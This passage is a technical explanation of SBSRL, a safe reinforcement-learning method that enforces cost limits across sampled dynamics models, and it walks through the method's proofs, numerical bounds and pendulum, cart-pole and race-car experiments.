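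In SBSRL, the lemma treats the true dynamics as fixed, not as a random draw from the Gaussian process, and the randomness comes only from the learner's own draws. Scenario optimization, an older method of planning with sampled models, does assume that the true dynamics are drawn at random, and it bounds the probability of a violation under the distribution they are drawn from.

The closeness must hold everywhere, and Gaussian noise can in principle move the robot to any state. An ordinary squared exponential process on an unbounded space exceeds every bound somewhere, so its small-ball probability is zero. To control the information gain, Vignola and colleagues suggest kernels that first map states and actions to a bounded set of features. This mapping also keeps the small-ball probability above zero. It implies that the prior guess is wrong in a similar way at all very distant states, which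 seems harmless if the robot almost never goes there.

### Safety in every episode

Suppose model m is κ-close. The distance between its prediction and the true one is then at most κ√d. The return-gap lemma for Gaussian noise turns this into a bound on the difference in expected cost:

$$\big|J_c(\pi,f_n^m)-J_c(\pi,f)\big|\;\le\;H\,C_{\max}\cdot H\cdot\frac{\kappa\sqrt d}{\sigma}\;=\;\frac{\kappa\sqrt d\,H^2C_{\max}}{\sigma}.$$

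SBSRL uses this amount as the tightening Δ. Every policy that passes the test has a cost of at most b − Δ in the close model, so its true expected cost is at most b − Δ + Δ = b. SBSRL must enforce the tightened limit in every sampled model because the close one can't be identified. The proof covers all policies at once, including the one SBSRL returns.

The argument still holds after clipping, because clipping never moves a sampled value farther from the true value as long as the error band contains the true value. For example, if the true value is 1.0 and the band runs from 0.8 to 1.3, clipping moves a sampled value of 1.6 to 1.3 and leaves 1.1 unchanged. The safety guarantee can therefore fail only if no sampled model is close to the true one or if an error band excludes the true value. Each of these has probability at most δ, so all episodes are safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

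The planning budget b − Δ stays fixed throughout learning, whereas OptPess-LP and DOPE raise theirs as data accumulates. Here Δ covers only the distance between the true dynamics and the closest sample. The rest of the uncertainty appears as disagreement among the M models, and clipping reduces that disagreement over time. In the example, policy D became acceptable because its forecast in model 2 changed, while the budget stayed at 9.

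### A safe policy always remains available

SBSRL stops when its planning problem has no solution. For this to mean anything, the cost limits alone must never rule out every policy.

The theorem's assumption about prior knowledge prevents this. It requires at least one policy to have an expected cost of at most b − ρ in every model whose predictions stay within B prior standard deviations of the prior guess in each coordinate. SBSRL clips its samples to this range before the first episode, and later clipping keeps them there if the error bands are correct. This initial safe policy therefore has an expected cost of at most b − ρ in all M models in every episode. If Δ is smaller than ρ, the policy always passes the cost test, so only the exploration requirement can end learning.

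This gives an upper limit on κ:

$$\kappa\;<\;\frac{\sigma\rho}{\sqrt d\,H^2C_{\max}} .$$

With noise σ = 0.1, a margin of ρ = 5, two state coordinates, 50 steps and a maximum cost of 1 per step, κ must be below about 0.00014. Doubling the number of steps reduces this limit to 0.000035.

At this level, the small-ball exponent is well above 3 even in a simple case. Suppose a drone's prior model is correct except for a steady wind, which adds an unknown constant to each of the two coordinates. If each constant has a prior variance of 1, it is within 0.00014 of zero with probability 0.00011, so the exponent is 9.1. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 13 billion models. An exponent of 3 corresponds to κ = 0.06, about 440 times the permitted value.

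Part of this comes from slack in the return-gap lemma. Applying the simulation lemma's tabular argument to Gaussian noise would make the tightening about five times smaller for 50 steps. κ could then be five times as large, and the wind example would need about 500 million models.

A better prior helps much more. If earlier data had reduced the prior standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, the number of models would fall from 13 billion to 1.3 million. A better prior also makes the assumption about the initial safe policy more realistic. With B = 2 and a standard deviation of 1, that policy must be safe even if the model is wrong by 2 units, or 20 times the noise level, in each coordinate at every step. Few useful policies could remain safe under errors that large, especially since the errors may change direction from one state to the next.

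Prajapat and colleagues simulated model predictive control with sampled models and showed how much earlier data can help. For a pendulum with 36 earlier measurements, they calculated that 70 models were enough for a closeness of 0.002 with 99.9% confidence. They estimated the small-ball probability by simulation, given these measurements, instead of using a general bound for the prior.

In a second simulation, a car had to change lanes in a 51-step manoeuvre. The predicted region the car could reach became tighter as the number of sampled models rose from 200 to 20,000 to 20 million, although the improvement eventually levelled off. The earlier method of Koller and colleagues allows the model error to differ at each step, and its predicted region became too large to compute after about 14 steps. A sampled function has the same error whenever the car returns to the same state and action, so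 the error can't vary independently at each step.

### The exploration threshold

By the version of the return-gap lemma that the learner can compute, the mean model's forecast error is at most a known multiple of the policy's total uncertainty. With β_n as the width of the error bands and G_max as the larger of the maximum reward and the maximum cost per step, the threshold that makes this error at most ε/2 is

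$$\theta_n=\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma}{2\,G_{\max}\,H\,\beta_n} .$$

The threshold falls slowly during learning because β_n grows with the information gain Γ. The same predicted standard deviation then gives a wider error band, so the learner must reduce uncertainty further to reach the same accuracy. With the numbers above, G_max = 1 and ε = 1, the threshold is 0.00011 when Γ is 20 and 0.000067 when Γ is 80. Spread over 50 steps, the first threshold is an uncertainty of about 1/45,000 of the noise level per step.

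### Counting the episodes before the stop

The proof that the learner stops is another pigeonhole argument. Every episode before the stop has a forecast uncertainty of at least θ_n, and the information gain bounds the total uncertainty the learner can encounter.

The requirement applies to the mean model, however, while the data comes from the real system. A policy might head for unfamiliar states in the model and never reach them in reality. The return-gap lemma limits this discrepancy too, because uncertainty is a bounded quantity that adds up over an episode just like a cost. If the prior variance is 1, it gives

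$$J_{u_n}(\pi,\mu_n)\;\le\;(1+\lambda_n)\,J_{u_n}(\pi,f),\qquad \lambda_n=\frac{\sqrt d\,H\beta_n}{\sigma} .$$

In the example with Γ = 20, 1 + λ_n is about 6,400, so the proof allows the model's predicted uncertainty to be up to about 6,400 times the uncertainty the robot encounters.

Suppose SBSRL has run N episodes without stopping. With high probability, the real expected uncertainty over these episodes adds up to at most H√N·R, where

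$$R=\sqrt{\frac{d\,\Gamma}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}}+\sqrt{2d\ln\frac1\delta} .$$

The first term of R comes from the information gain, and the second allows for a random trajectory being less informative than expected. The factor H appears because there are NH steps and the learner updates its model only after each episode, so it may visit the same uncertain state up to H times before the uncertainty falls.

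Since the threshold never rises, the N episodes have a forecast uncertainty of at least Nθ_N. Combining the two bounds gives

$$N\,\theta_N\;\le\;(1+\lambda_N)\,H\sqrt N\,R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\;\le\;\frac{4\,G_{\max}^2H^4\beta_N^2\,(1+\lambda_N)^2R^2}{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2} .$$

The left side eventually exceeds the right if Γ grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of observations, the same condition as for ActSafe. SBSRL must have stopped by then.

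Vignola and colleagues state that the algorithm stops after at most about C·Γ³/ε² episodes. The cube appears because β² grows like Γ, so β⁴R² grows like Γ³. The constant C grows with the horizon H as H⁶, because the formula contains H⁴ explicitly and (1 + λ)² adds another H². Doubling the episode length therefore multiplies the bound by 64, even without any growth in Γ. C also contains 1/σ⁴, although the theorem doesn't list the noise level σ among the quantities that C depends on.

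The bound is about 3 × 10²⁰ episodes with two coordinates, 50 steps and the other numbers from the example, if Γ stays at 20. It is about 4 × 10¹⁸ with the numbers from the ActSafe example (four coordinates and 20 steps), which is roughly half of ActSafe's count for a single expansion of its safe set. ActSafe's count also grows with the number of expansions, while SBSRL's does not, because its proof counts the uncertainty in each episode whether or not the set of permitted policies has grown.

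In an easy problem, SBSRL may stop long before it reaches this bound.

### What a stop proves

At the stop, every policy that passes the cost test has a total uncertainty below θ_n, so the mean model predicts its reward to within ε/2. Let π̂ be the returned policy and π̃ any other policy that passes the test. SBSRL chose π̂ because it has the highest reward in the mean model, which gives

$$J_r(\tilde\pi,f)\;\le\;J_r(\tilde\pi,\mu_n)+\frac\varepsilon2\;\le\;J_r(\hat\pi,\mu_n)+\frac\varepsilon2\;\le\;J_r(\hat\pi,f)+\varepsilon .$$

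This step requires only that the error bands are correct, not that any sampled model is κ-close. Nearly the same is true of the returned policy's safety. When the learner stops, the cost forecasts of all M models are within ε of the true cost for every policy that passes the test, so even with a single sampled model, the returned policy's cost would be at most b − Δ + ε. The learner therefore needs billions of models mainly to be safe before it stops, while their forecasts still differ.

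The stopping bound and the near-optimality result hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and the safety result also holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Each of these two probabilities accounts for two possible failures, and one of them, incorrect error bands, is common to both. That leaves three distinct failures, so all the guarantees hold at once with probability at least 1 − 3δ, or 85% for δ = 0.05.

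### Policies that the learner can reach

The comparison so far covers only policies that pass the cost test when the algorithm stops. A better policy might actually be safe but fail the test because one of the sampled models wrongly predicts a high cost. The low threshold does not help in this case, since it applies only to policies that pass.

Vignola and colleagues close this gap for policies that are connected to one of the initial safe policies by a continuous path of policies. Every policy on the path, including its endpoints, must have a true cost of at most b − ξ, where ξ is slightly larger than ε + Δ.

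This is enough because such a path starts at the initial safe policy, which passes the test, and never leaves the set of policies that pass, so the policy at its far end passes too. Suppose instead that the path leaves the set. A policy just before the exit and one just after it choose almost the same actions, so their total uncertainties are almost equal, provided that the prior guess and the kernel are Lipschitz continuous. The first policy's uncertainty is below θ_n, so the second's is at most slightly above it. Every sampled model therefore predicts the second policy's cost with an error of at most ε plus a tiny amount, which is less than ξ − Δ. The second policy's true cost is at most b − ξ, so its cost in every sampled model is at most (b − ξ) + (ξ − Δ) = b − Δ. It therefore passes the test, which contradicts the assumption that it lies outside the set.

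Suppose a car has to drive around a stack of tyres, and its initial policy passes on the left. The condition excludes policies that pass on the right, because gradually changing the initial policy into one of them would produce a policy in between that hits the tyres. The theorem therefore compares the returned policy only with policies that pass on the left, even if passing on the right is much faster.

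This restriction seems avoidable when the limit is on expected cost. The learner could choose at random between two policies at the start of each episode. If both policies meet the tightened limit, so does every mixture of them. Raising the probability of choosing the second policy from 0 to 1 gives a continuous path from left to right, and the same proof would apply to it. Vignola and colleagues don't consider mixtures, and an owner might not want them, because a mixture can meet the limit even when one of its policies breaks it.

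The margin ξ can be a larger handicap than the gap between left and right. If κ is 0.0001 in the running example, Δ is 3.5. With ε = 1 and a limit of 10, the theorem compares the returned policy only with policies that cost less than about 5.5. Reducing ξ to about 1.5 would require κ = 0.000014, which in the wind example takes 50 times as many models. The extra models only let the planner use more of the cost budget and don't make the learned dynamics more accurate.

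### Certifying that no policy is left

The stopping test requires showing that no policy is both safe in all M models and informative enough. For nonlinear dynamics, this is a non-convex optimization problem, so a planner may search for a long time without finding such a policy even though one exists.

If the planner finds a policy, the learner can check it by simulating it in the models. The learner is therefore unlikely to continue when it should stop, and the bound on the number of episodes still holds. Safety also still holds if the simulations are accurate enough. But if the planner overlooks an informative policy, SBSRL stops too early. The returned policy is still safe, but it may be far from optimal, and the learner cannot detect this from the data.

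Repeating the search from different starting points gives some evidence that no suitable policy exists. If each attempt had a 1% chance of finding one, 300 failures in a row would have a probability of only 5%. But the actual chance per attempt is unknown. A proof would need an upper bound on the uncertainty of all safe policies, and a planner that climbs towards a local maximum produces only lower bounds. Trying every policy on a grid works only for very small policy classes, since 10 parameters with 10 values each already give 10 billion policies.

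Checking a single policy also takes a lot of computation. Suppose each episode has 50 steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 per step. To estimate the cost in each model to within 0.1, with 95% confidence that all 66,000 estimates hold together, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.8 million simulated episodes per model, or over 100 billion for one candidate policy.

SageDynX's comparison of a pessimistic and an optimistic plan has a similar weakness. If the planner misses the best optimistic plan, the remaining potential looks smaller than it is and exploration can end too soon, whereas missing the best pessimistic plan only makes exploration last longer.

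Vignola and colleagues ran their Gaussian process experiments with the planner iCEM, which replaces the constraints with fixed penalties and so may miss the exploration requirement even when a suitable policy exists. In the four-policy example, A falls short of the threshold by 0.2. With a penalty of 5 per unit, A scores 12 − 1 = 11 and B scores 10. The planner therefore picks A, which makes it look as if no safe policy is informative enough, although B is. A higher penalty would avoid this particular mistake.

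### Pendulum and cart-pole experiments

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on ActSafe's two tasks, the pendulum and the cart-pole. The cost was the pendulum's speed in the first task and the cart's distance from the centre in the second. They used M = 30 models and five random seeds. The cart-pole learner received an initial dataset so that it could start safely.

SBSRL came close to the best possible reward on both tasks and stayed within the cost limit in every episode. A version that enforced the limit only in the mean model violated it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes before pursuing reward.

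These results support the idea of checking several models, but they don't test the theorem. By the lemma, 30 models are far too few. In the wind example, if the wind is at most one prior standard deviation in each coordinate, 30 samples guarantee with 95% confidence only that one of them is within about 0.69 of the truth. With 50 steps and noise of 0.1, the required tightening would be about 24,000, although an episode's total cost can't exceed 50. The experiments used a much smaller tightening, chosen by trial.

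The main experiments also didn't sample whole functions. They used TS1, which draws the next state independently from the Gaussian process's prediction at every simulated step. The resulting model can be inconsistent if a simulation visits the same state twice, so the safety proof doesn't apply. Vignola and colleagues separately compared TS1 with two methods that sample approximate functions. One draws the functions once from the prior and clips them, as the theorem describes. The other draws new functions from the updated Gaussian process before each episode. All three methods earned similar rewards. Only the one that redraws functions before each episode had any violations, which were small and occurred on the cart-pole.

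Drawing new models in each episode might reduce the number needed, because they already fit the data. The proof then has to allow for a failure in every episode. If episode n gets a failure probability of 6δ/(π²(n + 1)²), the total stays below δ. By the thousandth episode, this stricter requirement multiplies the number of models by only about six, before counting any reduction from fitting the data.

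The experiments used a constant, tuned exploration threshold because the theoretical value is hard to calculate. When the planner could no longer meet the threshold, the learner dropped the requirement and continued with the best safe policy it could find. If the threshold was too high, this happened early and SBSRL behaved almost as if it had no exploration requirement, while a threshold that was too low made learning take longer. The experiments therefore show how the exploration requirement affects learning, but not whether SBSRL stops at the right time.

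### Neural networks and a race car

The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points. For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues therefore used an ensemble of neural networks, as in the ActSafe experiments, with M = 5. The learner estimates a policy's cost separately under each network and enforces the limit for all five. It also has to learn the reward and cost functions, which the theorem assumes are known.

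Vignola and colleagues call this version a heuristic. Nothing guarantees that one of five trained networks is close to the true dynamics everywhere. The networks learn from the same data and may all make the same mistake in a region the data doesn't cover. Their predictions would then agree, and the learner would treat a wrong prediction as reliable.

They tested this version on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a race car. The learner first trained on a dataset from another policy, which was allowed to be unsafe, with the exploration requirement switched off. They repeated this training five times and ran five online trials from each result, for 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit throughout online learning on all five tasks. MBPO, a standard model-based method without extra caution, violated the limit on some of them. SOOPER was also safe,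 but SBSRL improved more on the initial reward.

They also varied the number of networks on a simulated cart-pole. Five were enough to keep the policy within the limit. With larger ensembles, the policy stayed further from the limit and earned slightly less reward, as expected if it has to satisfy more models.

The last test used the real race car from the SOOPER experiments, again with a goal behind tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and its limit of 15 allowed light contact. The controller ran 60 times per second, and delays in the motors and the motion-capture system made the car hard to predict. The learner therefore used a window of recent measurements and commands, which gave its model 45 inputs.

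Before learning online, SBSRL trained on 25,000 measured transitions, or about seven minutes of driving, from a safe but slow policy. It then drove 75 episodes with each of three random seeds. It earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the cost limit. A version that used only the average of the five cost forecasts had higher costs during training.
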